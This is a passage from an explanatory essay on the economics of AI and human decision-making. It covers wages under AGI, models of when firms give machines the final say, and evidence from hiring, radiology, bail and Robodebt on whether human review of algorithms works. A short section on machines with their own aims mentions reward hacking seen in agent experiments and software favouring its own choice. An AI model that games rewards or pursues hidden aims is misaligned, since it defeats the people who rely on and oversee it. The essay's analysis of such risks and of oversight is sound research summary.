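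He cites estimates that a human brain performs $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second and that all the world's computers might one day perform $10^{54}$. Eight billion brains at the top of that range come to less than $10^{28}$. These figures are very rough, and a program may need far more or far less computation than a brain to do the same job. But the result requires only that computing power keep growing much faster than the number of people.

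Restrepo's argument does not depend on a singularity either. When he lets machines do scientific research as well, growth gets faster but never becomes infinite, because he assumes that computing power grows at a steady rate.

Workers can get richer even as their share of income vanishes. Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI, and the example shows how that can happen. Working alone for ten hours, the reviewer could write eight reports in eight hours and review them in two. Working next to the machine, she earns at most $4 a day. But a machine-hour costs $10 and now produces 50 reports, so each report costs 20 cents and her $4 buys 20 of them.

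More generally, if people earned less in the new economy than in the old, some could set up a zone without AGI and live as they did before. That argument works only if they need nothing else that is scarce, but they would need land and energy, which the owners of the machines also want. Restrepo accepts this, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of both. The reviewer spends her wages on food and rent rather than reports, so she is better off only if the machines make those cheaper too.

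The transition to this long run could be rough. If firms know how to automate a job but lack the computing power, wages adjust gradually as more becomes available. If they have the computing power but don't yet know how to automate the job, its pay drops suddenly once machines can do the last of its tasks.

### What the model leaves out

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question several of Restrepo's assumptions in *Discussion*, their reply to his chapter. They doubt that computing power can replace every kind of work, such as that of athletes, since people watch sport partly for the human struggle. But they show that such exceptions hardly help workers as a whole. Restrepo's growth result holds as long as machines can do enough kinds of work for output to keep growing without the rest. Listing things that machines will never do is therefore a weak objection unless one of them is a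 bottleneck.

Thompson and colleagues' doubts about wages are more damaging. Restrepo compares a world with AGI to one with no automation, but workers already benefit from partial automation. They could lose from full automation, particularly since wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Restrepo also assumes that workers receive the full value of what they add. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could become so rich and politically powerful that this would no longer be true.

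They also question whether computing power will keep getting cheaper. The performance a dollar buys in ordinary microprocessors improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. AI chips kept improving quickly for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms made up for much of the slowdown. For language models, algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 were worth as much as a 22,000-fold increase in the computing power used for training. If both kinds of progress slow down, machine time stays expensive, and by the wage formula people can charge more for saving it. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for many tasks computer vision can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

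Evidence about which tasks are hard for machines goes out of date quickly, though. Thompson and colleagues used ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out and applying unfamiliar rules, as an example of a task that might need vastly more computing power. In August 2025 the best AI scored 16% on it, against 62% for the average person. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, the test made of real freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

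The index measures whether the work is good enough, not what it costs, so we can't use it to identify anyone's comparative advantage. It does show that professionals were still better at most of the projects, so their fees could still be justified without Ricardo's argument. But a freelancer who spent those 13 months retraining for something that machines did badly could easily have picked the wrong thing.

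### Why centaur chess stopped paying

Chess players have already seen a partnership with machines lose its value. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov then promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play together, and for a time people believed such a team would beat any computer playing alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess for a day and then played a hundred games against the best existing chess program without losing one. Susskind doubts that a human player now adds anything to a team with a machine. Chess is still thriving because people enjoy watching other people play.

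Comparative advantage did not keep people useful in centaur chess, where a person and a computer play as a team, because the team makes only one move at a time. In the example of the reports, the firm adds the person's 40 reviews to the machine's 480. In chess, the person's move replaces the computer's, so she helps only if hers is better, and that depends on absolute advantage. She can't help by saving the computer time either, since it already has enough time to play better than she does.

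Many important decisions involve a single choice. A bank has one cut-off for its loans, and a company either buys its rival or doesn't. Letting a person decide would free the machine for other work, but if the machine would choose better, its owner gains from this only when machine time is extraordinarily valuable.

Decisions that come in large numbers are more like reviews, because a bank can give some applications to a loan officer and the rest to software. But Simon assumed that both make equally good decisions. If the officer is less accurate, the bank has to weigh the cost of her mistakes against the machine time she saves. One extra default costs the hypothetical bank €6,000, far more than having software read the file. So comparative advantage protects people's work best where there is a lot to do and mistakes do little harm, and gives little protection in high-stakes decisions.

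### Keeping the work without the authority

Even where comparative advantage keeps people in work, it doesn't determine who is in charge. The reviewer in the example may have the power to stop a bad report, or the firm may record her objections and publish the report anyway. In both cases she does the same number of reviews and has the same ceiling on her pay.

Simon's executives keep their jobs because computers have a smaller lead in handling grievances than in choosing investments, so the computers choose the investments. The firm could employ as many executives as before, and even have them sign off on each investment, without giving them real authority over where the money goes. Comparative advantage would have worked as Simon said, but it would also have moved the more consequential decisions to the machines.

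People can also have authority without doing any work. A shareholder can vote to remove a company's directors because the law gives her that right, regardless of her skill. If labor's share of income fell to zero, the people who owned the computers could still have the legal right to decide what the computers were used for. Everybody else would be in a weaker position. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". Workers in that world might still have jobs, but they could no longer get their way by threatening to strike.

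## Incentives: when an organization should give a machine the final say

In Restrepo's long run, it would make little difference if people stopped working. In a company today, a manager who stops paying attention can still do a lot of damage. Her employer may therefore have good reason to leave her the final say, mainly to keep her attention, even where a machine would choose better.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) modeled when an organization should give a machine the final say. They started from Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate and replaced the boss's own research with a machine's.

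### A manager who has to look

Suppose a company wants to fill a job. In the model, the company is the principal, a hiring manager is the human agent, and the applicants are the projects. One applicant is the manager's favorite, worth $b$ to her and $\alpha B$ to the company. Another is the company's favorite, worth $B$ to the company and $\beta b$ to her. Some applicants are so bad that neither side would choose without knowing who is who, and leaving the job empty is worth zero to both. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between zero and one. The higher $\alpha$ is, the less the company loses if the manager's favorite is hired, and the higher $\beta$ is, the less the manager loses if the company's favorite is hired.

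The company first gives the final say to the manager or the machine. The manager then decides how hard to look, and learns about the applicants with probability $e$, at a cost to herself that rises with $e$. The machine learns about them with probability $E$ and at no extra cost. Whichever of them lacks the final say reports what it knows, and the other one chooses. The company's expected payoff is

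$$\text{manager decides: } e\alpha B + (1-e)EB$$

$$\text{machine decides: } EB + (1-E)e\alpha B$$

How hard the manager looks depends on what she gains by learning. If the machine decides, what she learns matters only when the machine has found nothing, so learning is worth $(1-E)b$ to her. If she decides, learning gets her $b$, but without it she could still take the machine's suggestion, which is worth $E\beta b$ to her on average, so learning is worth $(1-\beta E)b$.

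Both amounts shrink as $E$ rises, so she works less when the machine is better, whoever is in charge. The first shrinks faster, so she works harder when she has the final say. Athey and her co-authors describe the loss of effort as falling "asleep at the wheel."

### Where the final say should move

Suppose, for example, that $B$ and $b$ are 1, $\alpha$ is 0.9, $\beta$ is 0.5, and effort $e$ reduces the manager's payoff by $e^2/2$. If the manager decides, her effort is $1-0.5E$ and the company gets $0.9(1-0.5E)+0.5E^2$. If the machine decides, her effort is $1-E$ and the company gets $E+0.9(1-E)^2$.

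| Chance that the machine knows ($E$) | Her effort if she decides | Company's payoff | Her effort if the machine decides | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no machine) | 1.00 | 0.90 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the company has to use the machine, it should leave the manager in charge until $E$ reaches 0.875. But the company can get 0.9 without the machine, because a manager with nothing to fall back on always finds out about the applicants. Putting the machine in charge is better than that only when $E$ is above about 0.889. As $E$ rises, the best arrangement therefore switches directly from the manager working alone to the machine having the final say, and the company should never use the machine while leaving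 the manager in charge.

The company's payoff is the same on both sides of the jump, but the manager's effort falls from 1 to about 0.11. A tiny improvement in the software could therefore take away her final say and nearly all her reason to read applications, while the company gains almost nothing.

The jump depends on the chosen numbers, especially the assumption that the manager always learns the answer when she works alone. If she found effort twice as burdensome, she would learn it only half the time, and the company would get 0.45 without a machine. Any machine would then help. The company should show her the machine's suggestions and let her make the final decision up to 0.875, and put the machine in charge above that.

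The paper's simplified formulas set $\beta$ to 1, meaning that the manager values the company's preferred option as much as her own. She then works equally hard whether she or the machine decides, and a company that uses a machine at all should give it the final say. Giving the manager the final say motivates her only if she and the company want somewhat different things.

### Four kinds of machine

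Athey and colleagues derive four types of AI from who should decide and whether the company wants the best machine it can get.

| Type | Who decides | Machine the company wants | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Machine | As accurate as possible | The machine is nearly perfect |
| Augmentation | Person | As accurate as possible | The machine is weak, the person's aims are close to the company's, and her effort barely depends on the machine |
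| Unreliable | Machine | Less accurate than it could be | The machine is fairly strong and the person's aims are further from the company's, but her effort still matters and drops sharply as the machine improves |
| Antagonistic | Person | One whose suggestions she dislikes | The machine is weak and the person's aims are close to the company's, but her effort drops sharply as the machine improves |

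With the costs in the example, the company never wants a machine of middling quality, because either the best machine or no machine is always better. But suppose instead that the manager reads every file when there is at least an even chance that her reading will matter, and otherwise reads none. With the machine in charge, she reads everything when $E$ is 0.5 and the company gets 0.95, but she reads nothing when $E$ is 0.9 and the company gets 0.90, so the company does better with the worse machine.

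An antagonistic machine motivates a manager by making it unpleasant for her to be uninformed. If the manager whose effort costs twice as much stays in charge and $E$ is 0.5, the company gets 0.65. If the machine instead suggests people who are worth 0.9 to the company and almost nothing to her, she works a third harder to avoid having to accept them, and the company gets 0.675.

In an article for Stanford's business school, Miller (2020) gives Athey's own example. Software trained on the choices of hiring managers who prefer applicants like themselves will copy their bias, and the managers will be content with the results. Unbiased software may annoy them so much that they read every application to argue for the applicant who resembles them, which doesn't help a company that wanted to end the bias. The company could let the software overrule the managers, but then they would have less reason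 to read the applications.

### Managers who overrule hiring tests

There is little evidence on who should have the final say. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on AI and the design of work and found direct evidence on decision authority in only 14.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Half the workers who left did so within about 100 days, after weeks of paid training, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it.

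Managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner. Each standard deviation increase in overruling was associated with 6–7% shorter stays. The researchers estimated that a firm whose managers rarely overruled the test (the 10th percentile) would keep workers about 15% longer than a firm whose managers often did (the 90th).

To check whether those managers had only weak green applicants, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The managers do not seem to have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work either, since the researchers found no sign that overruling the test raised output per hour. However, the researchers could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants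 had all turned her down would appear to have overruled the test.

These managers were worse judges of candidates than the test, but the study does not show whether the firms should have taken the final say away from them. They all kept that authority, so nobody knows whether they would have kept interviewing carefully without it. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting managers' discretion might demoralize them, which is similar to the effect in the model.

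In *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) studied an inspections department that tried two algorithms, one more sophisticated than the other. Both predicted much better than the department had before. But inspectors often overrode the recommendations, partly to serve the department's other goals, and their overrides did not improve outcomes.

### Recruiters with better and worse machines

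Dell'Acqua tested the effect on effort directly in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hiring 181 professional recruiters to pick out applicants with strong math skills from 44 résumés each. The résumés described real people whose math scores were known from an international skills test. Some recruiters worked alone, and the others got recommendations from an AI whose accuracy they knew.

| AI's accuracy on its own | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per résumé |
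|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 |

The recruiters with the 75% machine did slightly better than those with the 85% machine, which is consistent with the model, but the gap was one percentage point and could easily be chance. The difference between the groups comes close to the usual threshold for statistical significance only on a second measure, which also counts how confident the recruiters were.

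The difference in time is much clearer, though it only partly fits the model. As predicted, recruiters spent less time with the 85% machine, the better of the two imperfect ones, than with the weaker one. But the model also predicts that people work hardest with no machine, whereas these recruiters spent about as long alone as with the 85% machine, and the weaker machine slowed them down.

The behavioral scientist Jason Collins draws the opposite lesson from the same figures. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), he points out that the machine alone was 85% accurate, while recruiters using it were 74% accurate, so the company would do best to remove the recruiters from the task. He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, because the two groups read descriptions of their machines that differed in several words as well as in the percentage.

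The last row of the table supports him. Recruiters whose machine was almost never wrong, and who had been told so, still overruled it often enough to get 15% of their decisions wrong. That can't happen in the model, where a person who has learned nothing knows that and accepts the machine's suggestion. Real people may put in the effort, learn little, and overrule the machine anyway.

The effect of machine advice also depends on the user's skill. Experienced recruiters gained more than novices from the 75% machine and less from the near-perfect one, because they were more willing to depart from the machine's advice. In customer support, AI suggestions helped novices work more like the best agents, while the best agents did slightly worse. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that agents of all skill levels based about 38% of their messages on the suggestions.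 The reviewers could not tell whether the best agents had relied on the AI too much or had failed to adapt its suggestions to what they knew.

### How much the lost effort matters

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked people recruited online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each person judged some statements with an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true and others without it. People put in 9–11% less effort when they saw the estimate, measured by the time they took and whether they looked things up. They still got more statements right with it (72.3%) than without it (68.9%). Making the AI's estimates less precise to keep people attentive would therefore have been a mistake in this task.

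Letting people decide every case was also a mistake, since the AI alone was right in 73.3% of cases. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and left the rest to people, which raised accuracy to 74.9%. Participants trusted the AI about as much as they should have, but they gave it too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information.

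That experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024. The researchers then estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assuming people responded to its estimates in the same way. Under the best policy, people's share of the cases would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and they would add only 0.4 percentage points to what the model achieves alone. The final say would pass to the machine gradually here because an organization can divide cases by the model's confidence, while in the hiring example it has only one decision to assign. But a company that had to pay for people's time might well automate everything before their share fell to 13.9%. Professional fact-checkers might also add more than these amateurs did.

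### Paying people to stay alert

Athey and her co-authors leave pay out of their model, but a company could try to get people to pay attention by offering them money instead of authority. This gets expensive as machines improve. Suppose a reviewer gets a bonus for each file that turns out correct, and checking a file takes effort she values at $1 and catches every mistake. If the machine is right 90% of the time, checking changes the result in one file out of ten, so the bonus has to be at least $10. The minimum rises to $100 at 99% and $1,000 at 99.9%. The company would also pay nearly all of these bonuses to a reviewer who never opened a file.

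Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general version: if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit. A reviewer can also defer to the machine without being lazy or overawed by it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a person may rationally accept a machine's answer even when she is more accurate, because working out her own answer takes more effort than the small improvement is worth to her.

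A company might do better to slip files with known mistakes into the pile and pay the reviewer for catching those mistakes. If she can't tell the planted files from the real ones, she has a reason to read everything. An unreliable machine is supposed to give her the same incentive, but planted files do so without adding mistakes to the real ones.

### A machine with aims of its own

In the hiring model, the machine either has no information or chooses exactly what the company would choose. Athey and her co-authors mention that giving an AI the "correct" objective is hard, but assume that the company has done it. Even their antagonistic machine is biased only because the company wants it to be. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025), a later model of who gets replaced, keeps this assumption. The employer bears the AI's cost of effort, so the AI has no incentive to shirk.

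The answer changes a great deal if the hiring software has a favorite applicant of its own, worth 0.8 to the company. Even software that knows everything about every applicant then gives the company only 0.8, less than the 0.9 it gets from the manager alone. To avoid this loss, the company would have to know what the software's favorite is worth before handing over the final say, and the reward hacking in Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents suggests that developers often discover such problems afterwards. Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, describes AI as moving from tool to advisor to agent to autonomous actor, and the hiring model covers the first two stages well but hardly covers the last.

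### Who takes the blame

The model leaves out blame for a bad hire, which in practice also affects effort. If a manager is blamed for her own mistakes but not for the machine's, its suggestions become more attractive to her. This amounts to a higher $\beta$ in the model, so she would make less effort even if she had the final say. Albright found signs of this among judges setting bail. In borderline cases, they made lenient decisions 50% more often when an algorithm recommended leniency, apparently because the recommendation protected them from blame if the defendant reoffended.

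The law could change these incentives by deciding who pays for mistakes. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) model how to divide liability between the person who uses an AI and the company that makes it and chooses how accurate it will be. Putting all the liability on the user may keep her alert, but it gives the company less reason to improve the AI.

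People can also be blamed for decisions they no longer make. Some of the finance workers in *From Tool to Agent* (2026) used software that approved or refused loans by itself, and their job was to tell customers the outcome.

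## Human review: what happens when people and machines decide together

A bank that keeps a loan officer to review its software's proposals hopes that she will catch the software's mistakes and that the proposals will help her avoid mistakes on her bad days. People who doubt that machines will displace human decision-makers often have this partnership in mind. If the two decide better together than either would alone, the bank has a reason to keep her even if the software alone decides better than she does.

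### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In nearly all of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. To compare very different tasks, the review expressed each performance gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary.

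People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. On average, then, an organization that cared only about what the researchers measured should have picked the better one and left the other out. The average hides large differences between kinds of experiment:

| Kind of experiment | Together, compared with the better of the two alone |
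|---|---|
| People chose among fixed options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |
| People were better than the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 of the 370 comparisons, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is probably real. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally between a person and an AI. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the AI to fill in the details. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and then the person chose between them.

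Whether people and AI are more accurate together than alone can depend on the task. In one experiment, participants spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%.

Suppose that people's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, and that working together changes the result only where exactly one of them is right. In 100 hotel reviews there would be about 48 such cases. Someone who always followed the AI would be right in 33 of them, but these participants were right in about 29. In 100 bird pictures there would be about 36 such cases, and participants were right in about 31. The participants who knew birds seem also to have known when they were wrong about them, while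 those who couldn't recognize fake reviews were also unable to tell when a judgment about a review was wrong.

Human reviewers add the most where they are already better than the machine. Machines are overtaking people at more and more tasks, which makes partnership with them less likely to preserve human decision-making in the long run.

The 2024 review mostly covered older kinds of AI, so its results might not hold for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI, reads them and adds their results to a running total. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

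The second figure has much less evidence behind it than the first, since only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. The researchers also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two bodies of research that barely overlap now show the same pattern. The update also found that people and AI did better together when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helped.

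### Trusting the machine too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. US immigration officers showed it when using a risk tool that advises them on whom to detain. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release, so it recommended detention far more often. Officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who did release someone. The software change had in effect changed the policy, even though officers remained free to disagree with the tool.

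People can also trust a machine too little. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which participants chose whether to rely on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. The hospital that dropped its formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because its errors looked silly had behaved in much the same way.

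Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise it after getting advice. People moved further toward the same advice if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. National security experts were an exception, giving the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did and making less accurate estimates as a result.

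The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail. A loan officer might trust new software too much in her first week and too little after a loan it recommended defaults. Simply telling her to trust it more, or less, could therefore make her decisions worse. Radiologists have shown that a person can make both mistakes with the same machine.

### Radiologists with an AI's opinion

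In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Depending on the case, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's estimate of how likely various conditions were, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and did not use patients' histories. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted a reading as accurate if it agreed with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

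The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates didn't make them more accurate on average. Their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, and they spent 4% longer on each patient, so they had not ignored it. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when it was unsure. The AI's estimate also helped radiologists who had been uncertain, but worsened the judgments of those who had been confidently and correctly ruling a condition out. People who combine information correctly do no worse on average when they have more of it, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly.

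Agarwal and colleagues estimated how. Their model can be written in terms of odds, where a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4:

$$\text{final odds} = (\text{AI's evidence})^{b} \times (\text{radiologist's own odds})^{d}$$

The AI's evidence is how many times more likely its result would be if the patient had the condition than if not. Someone who used both sources correctly would give a weight of 1 to the AI's evidence ($b$) and to her own judgment ($d$), provided that the evidence counted only what the AI added to what she already knew. The researchers call it automation bias when $b$ is larger than $d$, and automation neglect when it is smaller. The radiologists had a $b$ of 0.26 and a $d$ of 0.88, which is strong neglect.

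They also made the less obvious mistake of treating the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's result is 16 times likelier in a patient who has it than in one who doesn't. If the AI has noticed something she missed, the odds should rise to 4 to 1, a chance of 80%. If it is only reacting to a shadow she has already taken into account, she should stay at 20%. With the estimated weights, she says 38% in both cases, so she adjusts too little in the first and too much in the second.

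Because of these mistakes, the researchers concluded that radiologists should work "next to as opposed to with AI," with the two rarely reading the same case together. The AI should settle the cases where it is confident and leave the others to a radiologist, usually without showing her its estimate. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should read nearly everything if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, since a radiologist costs about $10 per patient. However costly a miss is, the best policy involves radiologists in only about half of cases.

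About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Neither experience nor skill at reading X-rays unaided reliably predicts who will improve, but people who are better at judging their own accuracy gain more. This is consistent with the results of the bird-picture task, where participants did well because they could tell which of their answers to doubt.

Radiologists as a group contributed information about the patient that the AI's estimates lacked, part of it from the clinical history. That advantage may not last, because the AI lacked patients' histories mainly for practical and privacy reasons, and Microsoft's newer diagnostic system collects the history itself. The algorithm also dates from 2019. A better one would probably leave fewer cases for radiologists, but they could still have difficulty combining its estimates with their own.

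### Judges who depart from the score

The simulations that showed gains from letting an algorithm choose whom to jail before trial assumed that courts would follow its ranking. But judges can overrule the algorithm, and two studies of these overrides reached different conclusions about whether the judges were making mistakes.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied felony sentencing in Virginia, which introduced a risk score in the early 2000s to encourage judges to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. Defendants who scored below a cut-off received a recommendation for an alternative, but the judge made the final decision. Defendants just below and just above the cut-off were nearly identical, so any difference in their sentences shows the effect of the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less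 likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Judges therefore paid attention to the score, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one. Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. The overall share of nonviolent offenders behind bars stayed the same, and they found no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended.

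Young defendants partly explain the disappointing results. They had high risk scores because youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame.

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always followed the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of going to jail or prison | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
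| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

Many of these judges were probably pursuing an aim other than preventing reoffending, and so exercising what economists call judgment. A researcher who scored them only on reoffending would wrongly conclude that they predicted badly. In the later version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Weighing those results against each other requires a view about blame, which the risk score does not include.

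Discretion allowed judges to be lenient with young defendants but also harsher with Black defendants. According to Stevenson and Doleac's online appendix, when the judge, the risk score and the recommended sentence were the same, young defendants got sentences about 23% shorter than others, and Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer.

The tool was also not very accurate. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, its score ranks them correctly only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The researchers built a more elaborate score with extra data and reached 59%. Judges seem to have used the tool less over time, and many barely knew how it worked. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges called themselves "very familiar" with the tool.

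Bail gives a cleaner test of prediction because the law lets judges pursue fewer aims. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges in that city may consider only whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The judges received a report with a risk score, a recommendation and some facts that the algorithm didn't use. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

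A judge might overrule an algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, much as in the New York bail simulation. The records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this from the results of judges who had released nearly everyone with similar scores. This works because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

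By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides raised the rate of missed appearances and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by overriding at random.

The other 10% beat the algorithm. They were no more experienced than the other judges and were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants, but they seem to have made better use of facts it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more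 low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges much better than they could tell which judges were good, even with about 600 cases per judge. A court that tried to let only those 10% overrule the algorithm would often pick the wrong judges. It might do better to teach all its judges what the best ones look for, though nobody has tested whether that works.

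Public pressure doesn't seem to improve outcomes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterward. Missed appearances and new arrests hardly changed.

Human reviewers have done more good in child welfare. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) studied a tool that advises child-welfare workers and found that racial and socioeconomic disparities in the workers' decisions were substantially smaller than those the algorithm would have produced alone. Introducing the tool had not reduced disparities compared with earlier practice, but the workers had kept it from increasing them.

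### Robodebt

Under its Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, the Australian government applied a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people and removed most of the human checking. The aim was to find welfare recipients who had been overpaid. Recipients reported their income every two weeks, while the tax office had a figure for the whole year. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't provide evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

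Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing in the other half, when she was on benefits. Her annual income was A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system would count A$500 as unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits, although she had reported her income correctly.

Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to prove the system wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. In 2021 Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and a royal commission later called the scheme "crude and cruel."

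Nobody needed expertise in AI to see the error, because the calculation was simple division. From 2017, some members of an appeals tribunal canceled individual debts because an average didn't prove that anyone had been overpaid. Each ruling applied only to the case before the tribunal. The government did not appeal these rulings, but it kept using the method on everyone else.

### Can required review make things worse?

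Ben Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks that governments rely far too much on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to provide it. Reviewers defer to bad advice, override good advice and often can't tell one from the other. The requirement also does harm, because an agency can justify adopting a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and the agency and the vendor can blame that official when something goes wrong.

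Robodebt fits only part of this argument, since the government had cut human review rather than hidden behind it. It would have fit fully if an official had approved each debt after a glance at the averaged figure. The debts would have been just as wrong, but the scheme would have been easier to defend. Reviewers often have little time for more than a glance. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

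Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed kind of review works, before the public decides whether to allow it. His critics could reply that organizations can design review well and measure the results, and Green could largely agree. The bail researchers measured whether overrides helped, and the radiology researchers found out which cases a hospital should give to whom. The dispute is mainly about what an agency should do before it has such evidence. If it is allowed to assume that review works, Green's objection applies to most of the systems now in use.

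Better design can involve training. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have neglected what people learn while they work with AI. A radiologist who finds out which of her disagreements with the AI were justified could gradually learn when to trust it. A loan officer would wait years for the same feedback, and would never get it for the applicants she refused.

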